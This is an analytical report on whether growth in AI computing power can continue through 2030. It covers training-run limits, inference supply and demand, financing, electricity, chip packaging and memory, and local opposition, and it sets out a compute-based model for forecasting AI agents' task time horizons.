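| Growth of the largest run | Growth of the stock | Years until one run needs the whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 2.5× | 5.6 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 7.1 |
| 5× | 3× | 9.6 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 10.5 |

No developer will ever train on every chip in the world, so the 5× annual growth in training runs must slow before they reach that size. A single company's fleet is a much closer limit. By the same calculation, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e could have performed about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and a run the size of Grok 4's would have used 8% of that. If OpenAI's fleet kept growing 4× a year, runs growing 5× a year would take 11 years to fill it. If OpenAI stopped gaining share and its fleet grew only 2.5× a year, they would fill it in 3.6 years. If OpenAI also kept half of its chips for experiments and customers, they would fill the other half in 2.6 years.

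Training time is another limit. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Without the contribution from longer runs, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 5^(2/3), or 2.9×, unless developers added chips faster. At that rate, the compute used in the largest run would grow only slightly faster than a stock growing 2.5× a year. A nine-month run could use 2.7 times as many operations as the 100-day run in the example, but this would postpone the seven-year limit by less than a year and a half.

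Developers may also put more of their compute into experiments and inference, rather than larger training runs, if larger models disappoint or training data runs short. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The LessWrong post forecasts a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, about 15 times its figure for 2026, but with less than a quarter of the training data that such a model could use.

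### Whether demand for inference is outgrowing supply

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Epoch AI argued that demand for inference was growing about 10× a year while the world's capacity to supply it grew 3.4×. The supply estimate covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model.

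Suppose that one 72-chip GB200 rack handles B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Stored at half a byte each, the parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read them from memory. It must do so for every output token, which takes about 869 milliseconds per batch however many requests there are. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can read memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

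time per batch in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B.

The two are equal at 869 requests. Below that number, adding requests raises output because one read of the parameters serves them all. Above it, arithmetic limits output to 1,000 tokens per 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI's fuller model gives slightly less, and fitting it to SemiAnalysis's measurements cuts the figure to about 400,000. On that basis, 27,000 such racks and 21,000 of the faster GB300 type would together produce 20 billion tokens per second, the top of Epoch AI's range. Inputs of 25,000 tokens, a typical length for coding agents, reduce the total to 6 billion, and inputs of 128,000 tokens reduce it to 500 million, the bottom of the range.

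Epoch AI estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. At 1 million to 25 million output tokens each per day, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The 10× growth rate comes from the number of tokens Google processes and from the research firm Exponential View's estimate for all providers.

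If demand grows 10× a year and supply 3.4×, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold each year. Current supply for typical coding work is 6 billion tokens per second. Demand would overtake supply in under five months if it is now 4 billion tokens per second, or in a little over three years if it is now 200 million. The growth rates suggest a shortage, but current demand is too uncertain to predict when it would begin.

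Demand for a model of fixed size may also have grown much more slowly than the token count. Google and Exponential View count tokens that providers processed, so the available chips must have been able to handle them. If processed tokens grew 10× while hardware capacity grew 3.4×, providers made up the difference by using smaller models, running them more efficiently or filling idle chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know how large the models behind these tokens were.

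Later work from Epoch AI also complicates the argument. Li found that capacity for agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, which narrows the gap, although demand growing 10-fold a year would still outgrow supply by a factor of 2.2 a year. In September 2026 Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If even a quarter of that fall came from models needing less compute for the same task, existing uses would need far less capacity each year. But cheaper AI also attracts new uses, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that use was growing faster than costs were falling. In October Li and Bye asked instead whether there would be enough work for all the agents that the new chips could run.

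Capacity did become tight in 2026. The price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May, and Anthropic reduced what customers could use at peak hours. Software developers also complained about usage limits and the blocking of third-party tools, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. But a 30% price rise is modest compared with a gap that supposedly widens almost threefold every year. Customers and providers evidently adjusted, and Epoch AI expects them to keep doing so by reserving the largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as coding, and using smaller ones for everyday requests.

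## What could slow the growth

If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030, the industry would need far more money, electricity and factory output than it uses now, and many more places would have to accept a large data centre.

### What the trend would need by 2030

On trend, chip makers add about 30 million H100e in 2026, which brings the stock to 50 million. Because chips keep improving, the other quantities can grow more slowly than 2.5 times a year. Suppose that the average new chip gets 1.6 times as fast each year, as in the leading systems up to 2025, that computing power per watt rises 40% a year, and that computing power per dollar rises 30%. Then the yearly growth factors are

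- chips sold: 2.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.6
- power for the new chips: 2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8
- spending: 2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.9

The assumptions for 2026 are 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e) per chip and a million H100e per gigawatt of site power, including cooling. *The Compute Coalition* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) puts worldwide spending on data centres this year at almost $1 trillion.

| Year | Additions (H100e) | Stock at year end (H100e) | Chips sold | Power for new chips | Spending |
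|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 million | 50 million | 12 million | 30 GW | $1.0 trillion |
| 2027 | 75 million | 125 million | 19 million | 54 GW | $1.9 trillion |
| 2028 | 190 million | 310 million | 29 million | 96 GW | $3.7 trillion |
| 2029 | 470 million | 780 million | 46 million | 170 GW | $7.1 trillion |
| 2030 | 1.2 billion | 2.0 billion | 72 million | 305 GW | $14 trillion |

If growth of 2.5 times a year continued through 2030, the fleet at the end of that year, including the roughly 30 gigawatts of chips sold before 2026, would need nearly 700 gigawatts at full load. American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. Spending in 2030 would equal about 40% of current US GDP. Growth at this rate will therefore almost certainly end before 2030, but it is unclear when it will slow and by how much.

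### Money

The five hyperscalers do most of the spending. Their capital expenditure rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and should reach about $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026, Brookings Institution) puts the 2026 figure above $800 billion. That would for the first time exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment.

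Epoch AI finds that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown only 23% a year. On those trends, Oracle's spending already exceeds its operating cash flow, Amazon's was overtaking it in mid-2026, and Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft follow in 2027 and 2028. If spending and operating cash flow both started at $800 billion and kept growing at those rates for two years, the five companies would spend $2.3 trillion a year and generate $1.2 trillion in operating cash flow.

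A company that crosses the line must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). A company in this position can still be profitable because accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years, and all five still report growing profits.

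#### The Brookings estimate

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, starts from the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads leave 167 megawatts for computing equipment, enough for about 1,170 racks, each holding 72 Nvidia chips and costing $4 million. With networking and storage, the equipment costs $5.6 billion. The building adds $2.2 billion and the power connection $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

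The second input is a list of American projects that developers have announced or begun. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 would cost $7.5 trillion. The paper's total for 2025 to 2032 is higher, at $10.3 trillion, because it includes early spending on the later projects and an assumed 4% annual rise in the cost per megawatt.

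This averages 3.6% of GDP a year. In an interview about the paper (许, *史上最大投资潮*, published in Chinese translation), Van Nieuwerburgh put railway investment between 1870 and 1890 at 2.2% of GDP, and the highway and telecoms booms at about 1.1% each. Faster economic growth lowers the AI figure only slightly, to about 3% if the economy grows 4% a year after inflation. Investment in computing infrastructure had reached 1.4% of US GDP by the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so spending would have to rise well above its present share to meet that average.

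The cost per gigawatt is disputed. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* cites estimates of $36 billion from analysts at Bernstein and $60 billion to $80 billion from Nvidia's Huang. The list of projects is even less reliable. The research firm BloombergNEF expects total American data-centre capacity, including what is already running, to reach only 194 gigawatts by 2035. If BloombergNEF is right, much of the planned 183 gigawatts will be built late or never. The $10.3 trillion is therefore better read as the cost of carrying out announced plans than as a forecast.

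#### Who carries the debt

Investors outside the technology industry already supply much of the money. Meta's Hyperion site is the best-documented case. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. The project has a capacity of about 2 gigawatts, so it cost about $15 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the Brookings estimate of $13 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power, so the $30 billion probably excludes chips.

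Meta will rent the site on five successive four-year leases from 2029. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Meta will certainly owe either the rent or the guarantee, yet under current accounting rules neither appears on its balance sheet. The arrangement costs Meta at least one percentage point of extra interest, or more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. The rating agency Moody's found about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion were off their balance sheets.

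If debt funds 90% of a project's value, a 10% fall in that value wipes out the owners' stake, and lenders bear any further loss. Van Nieuwerburgh roughly estimates that such structures hold $1.4 trillion of debt, about half of it owed to banks. The lenders depend on a few tenants whose fortunes rise and fall together, and the newest chips could make a building obsolete long before its debt falls due in 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh expects an eventual glut, "just like we do in every real estate cycle" (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*), but thinks it is too early to call the debt a danger to the whole financial system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has asked AI companies to issue fewer long-term bonds while government borrowing costs are rising.

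#### Why lenders have kept lending

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's example to argue that financing is unlikely to limit growth in the near term. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly all of the $50 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites.

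Most of this debt has a guarantor. Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, covers most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support for the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last. Some investors were therefore willing to accept the risk that Anthropic stops paying, at a higher interest rate.

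The guarantees also concentrate risk. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as it had to pay Anthropic's lenders. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone could require up to $700 billion of debt, and one successful $35 billion deal is limited evidence that the scheme would work at that scale. The Information disagrees with Epoch AI and argues that capital is already the main bottleneck. Its article draws on a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, which borrow on worse terms than the hyperscalers.

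Repayment of the debt ultimately depends on AI companies' revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

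Brown reports that the infrastructure in the Brookings paper would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years to earn a 10% return. Anthropic and OpenAI together now have annualised revenue of about $118 billion. To supply all of the $3.7 trillion, their revenue would have to grow 31-fold in six years, or about 1.8-fold each year. The actual requirement is lower because advertising revenue and other cloud customers also pay for the hardware. Anthropic has so far grown much faster than 1.8-fold a year, but OpenAI's last two months show that such growth can stall.

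Analysts expect the hyperscalers' spending to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027, according to Vanguard. The hyperscalers own about 71% of AI chips, so worldwide spending might be $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Staying on trend would take $1.9 trillion in 2027 and $3.7 trillion in 2028. Analysts have been far too cautious before, and raised their forecast for 2026 by half between January and July. If spending exceeded their current forecasts by the same proportion, it would be enough to stay on trend in 2027 but not in 2028.

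### Electricity

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the present amount, if governments keep to their stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, or some 380 terawatt-hours a year, which is an average of 44 gigawatts. Large AI sites average 60 to 80% of their capacity, so that much use implies 55 to 70 gigawatts of new sites. If the 2.5-fold trend continued, new sites would reach that total before the end of 2027.

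Past forecasts of this kind have been too low. S&P Global (2026) expected American data centres to need 58 gigawatts from the grid in 2025, but they drew 64. In less than a year it raised its forecast for 2030 from 117 to 183 gigawatts. (The 183 gigawatts in the Brookings paper is a different quantity, new construction by 2032.) BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) raised its forecast for 2030 by 52% in seven months, to 118 gigawatts.

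Even these higher forecasts fall well short of the trend. BloombergNEF's chip-based scenario places about 64% of new AI capacity in the United States. At that share, the trend would add 53 gigawatts there in 2026 and 2027. If S&P's 64 gigawatts is the starting point, BloombergNEF's forecast implies that American data centres of every kind will add the same amount between 2025 and 2030. S&P forecasts a larger increase, which the trend would reach by about the end of 2028.

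#### Why connection takes so long

Before a large site can draw power, the grid operator has to check that its lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. Transmission lines take about ten years in the United States, and new power stations have waited around five years for a connection, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits to growth. A large transformer can take two years to arrive. BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data-centre demand in one year. For the trend to continue, it would have to connect about 19 gigawatts in 2026 and 34 in 2027.

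Much of the time it takes to develop a data centre passes before construction starts. BloombergNEF finds that hyperscalers take 5.3 years to develop a site, including three years of preparation, while other developers take 8.4 years, including 5.7 of preparation. Of the 100 largest American projects, 52, totalling 87 gigawatts, belong to companies that have never built a data centre.

#### Ways around the grid

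Developers can generate power on site, usually with gas. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt, while the Brookings paper puts the cost of an AI campus at $41,000 per kilowatt. Few owners would leave a campus idle to avoid the expense of a gas plant, even if they also had to pay for spare generators and high-priced fuel. Winter-Levy and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, over 5% of its lifetime value. A company should be willing to pay double the usual price for electricity to open a year sooner.

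Growth could slow if builders cannot install gas plants fast enough. Developers have announced 124 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity for American data centres, but BloombergNEF found planned opening dates for only 56% of it. If the grid keeps connecting no more than 10 gigawatts a year, the United States will need 48 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2035 just to meet BloombergNEF's main forecast. Continuing the 2.5-fold trend would require about 48 gigawatts in 2028 alone. American companies have expanded gas capacity quickly before, but the average of 25 gigawatts a year they added in the 2000s is only about half the pace the trend would require.

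Data centres could also use the grid more flexibly. Utilities size their networks for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so much of the capacity is otherwise idle. A site that cut its consumption in those hours, by pausing training or moving requests elsewhere, could connect without waiting for new lines. Crux's *The trillion-dollar collision between AI and the grid* claims that modest flexibility would free more than 100 gigawatts in the United States. Crux finances energy projects, and its estimate assumes that operators and utilities everywhere would agree terms. Flexibility still makes economic sense for a site, because cutting power by a quarter for 1% of the year would lose it only about 0.25% of its computing time, far less than it would lose by waiting a year to connect.

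Some of the growth could move abroad. In Winter-Levy and colleagues' financial model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive locations, mainly because large projects there move fastest. An extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. But the International Energy Agency counts Finland, Denmark, Texas and Northern Virginia among the places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support.

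### Chip factories and memory

A finished AI chip combines processor silicon with stacks of fast memory. Manufacturers place them side by side on a thin base that carries thousands of very fine connections, a step called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia, using a process known as CoWoS. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacked chips wired vertically through the silicon. It lets the processor read far more data per second than ordinary memory does.

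Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processor silicon, limited output when Epoch AI studied the industry in 2024. Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for the relevant type of silicon, so AI companies could outbid phone makers for more, but packaging plants had no similar capacity to redirect. TSMC planned to raise its packaging output from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a month at the end of 2024, and to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. New plants need newly trained staff and specialised machines from many suppliers, and a factory for the silicon takes several years to build and equip.

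If each piece of processor silicon gets 40% faster every year, packaging output must grow about 80% a year to sustain the trend. That is above TSMC's plan but within the range of its recent expansions, which ran from 30% to 100% a year. Memory could be the tighter limit. Faster chips generally need more memory to keep them busy, so if the ratio of memory to computing power stays constant, HBM output must grow 2.5 times a year, or 150%. The forecasts in the 2024 study were for 45% to 60%.

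Memory makers can switch factories from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They did so on a large scale in 2024, when HBM output was due to double or triple. Switching raises the price of memory for all other computers, and it cannot continue once most production has moved. Only three companies make HBM. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (New Kerala, 2026), citing the investment bank Jefferies, reported that supply constraints gave them unprecedented pricing power in 2026. In November, the International Energy Agency also listed shortages of packaging and memory among the constraints on data centres.

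More money would increase chip production, but only after a delay. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could pay for TSMC's capital spending over the previous three years. Customers could therefore afford to finance new factories, but TSMC has reason to be careful because it would still own them if demand collapsed. Separately, a conflict over Taiwan could stop most of the world's AI chip production at once, regardless of investment, because production is so concentrated there.

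### Local opposition

Data centres need local permits, and residents often object to the noise, water use or effect on electricity bills. Winter-Levy and colleagues list political opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules among the constraints tightening in the United States.

Disputes harm developers mainly by delaying them, and the least experienced companies already spend longest on the stages before construction. Politicians can also withdraw subsidies. For a 100-megawatt American data centre, losing the usual state tax incentives costs roughly $300 million, about 60% as much as a year's delay, and Van Nieuwerburgh says some states have begun to withdraw theirs.

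Local opposition has not so far reduced the total capacity being planned or built. The list of announced American projects grew by 101 gigawatts between December 2025 and July 2026, according to BloombergNEF. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, found from three industry surveys that construction was still accelerating in August despite community resistance. A developer refused in one county can apply in the next. To slow global growth, opponents would probably need restrictions covering whole states or the country, and these would have the most effect if they also blocked the on-site gas plants that developers use to avoid the grid.

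### An earlier forecast of the limits

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether the largest training run could keep growing fourfold each year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. It also examined training data and the delays in passing signals through a very large model, and expected both to allow runs at least about that large. It did not study whether investors would pay for them.

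Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

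More than two years later, the build-out is ahead of most of the study's estimates:

| Quantity | 2024 study, for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of all US data centres | Up to 90 GW | 64 GW from the grid in 2025; forecasts for 2030 of 118 and 183 GW |
| Power of US AI data centres | 30 GW | 30 to 40 GW of chips delivered, on trend |
| Largest campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1.7 GW |
| World's chips needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP | About 100 million H100e | About 50 million H100e |
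| Largest training run | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | About 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

The AI power estimate was the furthest off. The study assumed growth of about 47% a year from 3 gigawatts in 2023. This fitted at first, since Epoch AI later used a figure of 5 gigawatts for American AI capacity, but the world's stock of chips then tripled in 2025. The study had deliberately capped its assumed power supply at what utilities and analysts were forecasting, and those forecasts poorly predicted how much power determined buyers could obtain.

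The largest training run is close to the study's path. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, and quadrupling every year would bring that to 1.4 × 10^27 by the spring of 2026. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 from there would take growth of about 2.9 times a year. In a 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI repeated its main conclusion but added tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment to the credible reasons for a slowdown.

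### Which limit comes first

On present evidence, electricity is the first limit on growth. Some delivered chips, including some of Microsoft's, have already had to wait for a site with power. BloombergNEF's comparison of chip sales with power supply also suggests that power will run short before chips do. By 2033, the chips that analysts expect companies to buy would need 63 gigawatts more American capacity than BloombergNEF thinks developers can build. Even that scenario assumes much slower growth than today's, with the world adding 325 gigawatts between 2023 and 2033, a total that the 2.5-fold trend would pass in 2029.

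Power shortages can delay installation for a while without reducing sales, because buyers can stockpile chips or use them to replace older ones. But chips lose value quickly, so buyers will not stockpile them for years. Money is likely to become a tighter limit than power around 2028, when continuing the trend would require more than twice the spending that analysts expect. A memory shortage could come sooner than either, but the evidence for its size is weaker.

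A limit on electrical power would slow the growth of compute but not stop it, because chips keep becoming more efficient. If builders worldwide could power 40 gigawatts of new chips each year from 2027, a third more than in 2026, the stock would reach about 450 million H100e at the end of 2030. At 54 gigawatts a year, it would reach about 590 million. If spending followed the analysts' forecasts, it would reach about 410 million. In all three cases, the stock would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 a year on average from the end of 2026 and end the decade at eight to twelve times its present size, compared with 39 times if the trend continued.

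## Forecasting AI capability from compute growth

Many forecasts of AI progress treat compute as its main cause. The argument has five steps:

1. Models improve predictably when developers spend more compute on training them.
2. Better algorithms get more out of each unit of training compute.
3. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas.
4. Compute will keep growing.
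5. AI capability will therefore keep growing too, at a rate that depends on the growth of compute.

Limits on power and money will probably slow the growth of compute before 2030. If the rest of the argument holds, AI progress will slow as well.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of text used to train it. Researchers find it by training many models of different sizes. The error, called the loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. In 2022 DeepMind researchers published a well-known scaling law alongside a model called Chinchilla:

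loss = c₀ + c₁ ÷ N^0.34 + c₂ ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant c₀ is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with 100 times as much compute can make both N and D ten times larger. The second term then shrinks by a factor of 2.2 and the third by 1.9. Each hundredfold increase in compute therefore roughly halves the error above c₀.

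Better algorithms have a similar effect to more compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, a training run that uses it is equivalent to one with three times the compute under the old method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5× a year, effective compute grows 17.5× a year.

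Scaling laws predict loss, but a lower loss does not directly show which tasks a model can do. Forecasters therefore need a separate measure of capability, and many use the time horizon.

### The time horizon

The research group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

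An agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people timed for the human comparison knew no more about the project than a new employee would.

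From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, rising from a few seconds for GPT-2 to several hours. The rate of growth is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would shift a forecast date by about eight months at the seven-month pace.

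### Deriving the horizon's growth from compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the five-step argument into a small mathematical model. It has five quantities:

- Y, the 50% time horizon
- C, the compute for training a model
- E, the compute for experiments
- A, the multiplier from better algorithms
- R, a developer's total research compute, equal to C + E

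The model starts by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Let g stand for a quantity's growth rate, meaning the rate of change of its logarithm. Growth of 3.3× a year, for example, is a growth rate of ln 3.3 ≈ 1.19. Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating gives

g(Y) = ε × [g(A) + g(C)],

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

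The second assumption, which comes from the economics of innovation, concerns the speed at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

More experiments bring faster progress, and λ sets by how much. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Dividing both sides by A gives

g(A) ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β.

When experiment compute grows steadily, this expression settles at a constant value. If algorithms improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down; if they improve too slowly, the opposite happens. The two terms therefore end up growing at the same rate, so that β × g(A) = λ × g(E), or

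g(A) = (λ ÷ β) × g(E).

The adjustment takes only months when compute grows as fast as it has recently. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, C and E both grow at the rate of R. Substituting these results into the equation for g(Y) gives

g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g(R).

Only ε could still vary. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it is constant, because both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If so, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, and halving the growth rate of research compute would also halve the horizon's.

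In an earlier estimate for OpenAI, λ/β is about 0.95. The multiplier is then 0.45 × 1.95 ≈ 0.9, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as research compute. OpenAI's two trends do have nearly the same slope. But this is weak evidence that one causes the other, because both trends are smooth and anything else that grew steadily over the same six years would fit as well.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

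Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory more directly by looking at models that differ in training compute but share the same algorithms, such as those within Meta's Llama 3.1 family or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. If ε is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, all with the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, which gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude in compute. A single slope explained most of the variation within the families, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). But the line flattened for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the largest had less text per parameter than the smallest. The researchers used the Chinchilla equation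 to calculate how much compute a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss. This adjustment raised R² to 0.949.

A curve that bends downwards fits slightly better, at 0.972. If the bend is real, each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less, and a slowdown in compute growth would delay a one-week horizon by seven years rather than two. Data from two model families are not enough to determine which shape is right, and the largest Llama model used only a small fraction of the compute behind today's leading models.

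The same slope gives a rough estimate of algorithmic progress, because any growth in the horizon that training compute cannot explain must come from better algorithms. The figure of 3.5× a year comes from this calculation, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.9× to 37×.

### What slower compute growth would do

Suppose that the horizon and research compute grow at the same rate. If compute grows 3.3× a year, the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth slows to 2.5× a year, the new doubling time is

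7 × ln 3.3 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 9.1 months.

A one-hour horizon would grow to about 390 hours over five years at the faster rate, and to about 98 hours at the slower rate.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. On those projections, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. With that slowdown, AI agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

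The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Take a horizon that doubles every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that:

| Doublings needed | Months without a slowdown | Months with a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 28 | None |
| 8 | 56 | 76 | 20 months |
| 10 | 70 | 104 | 34 months |

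A compute slowdown in 2028 would not affect what AI can do by then, but it could delay later milestones by many years.

### Whose compute to count

The model uses one developer's research compute, since a developer can train only on the chips it owns or rents. The world total matters more in the long run, because once a developer's share stops rising, its compute can grow no faster than the total. In the worked example, growth slows from 3.3× to 2.5× a year, which is roughly the slowdown a developer would then face if the world total grew as fast as additions to it do now.

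Experiments at one company also help its rivals, because researchers publish papers and change jobs. The amount of compute that contributes to a developer's algorithmic progress is therefore somewhere between its own and the whole industry's, and a company that fell behind in compute could still benefit from its rivals' progress.

OpenAI's record in 2025 shows how much the choice matters. Its fleet grew 4.5×, but its spending on research compute rose only 1.6×. If each dollar bought 30% more computing power than the year before, research compute grew about 2.1×. On the model's assumptions, OpenAI's horizon should then have doubled roughly every 11 months. In METR's measurements, collected by Epoch AI, it rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a doubling time of less than six months. Research compute alone would explain this only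 if each dollar had bought nearly three times as much computing power as in 2024.

Whitfill and colleagues built their model for long-run averages, and one year's spending estimate could easily be wrong. But the mismatch is large enough to suggest that something other than research compute drove much of the progress in 2025.

### The speed-up of 2024

AI progress accelerated in 2024, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted their scores with a single straight line and with two lines joined at a break. The best-fitting break was in April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before the break and 15.5 points per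 year after it.

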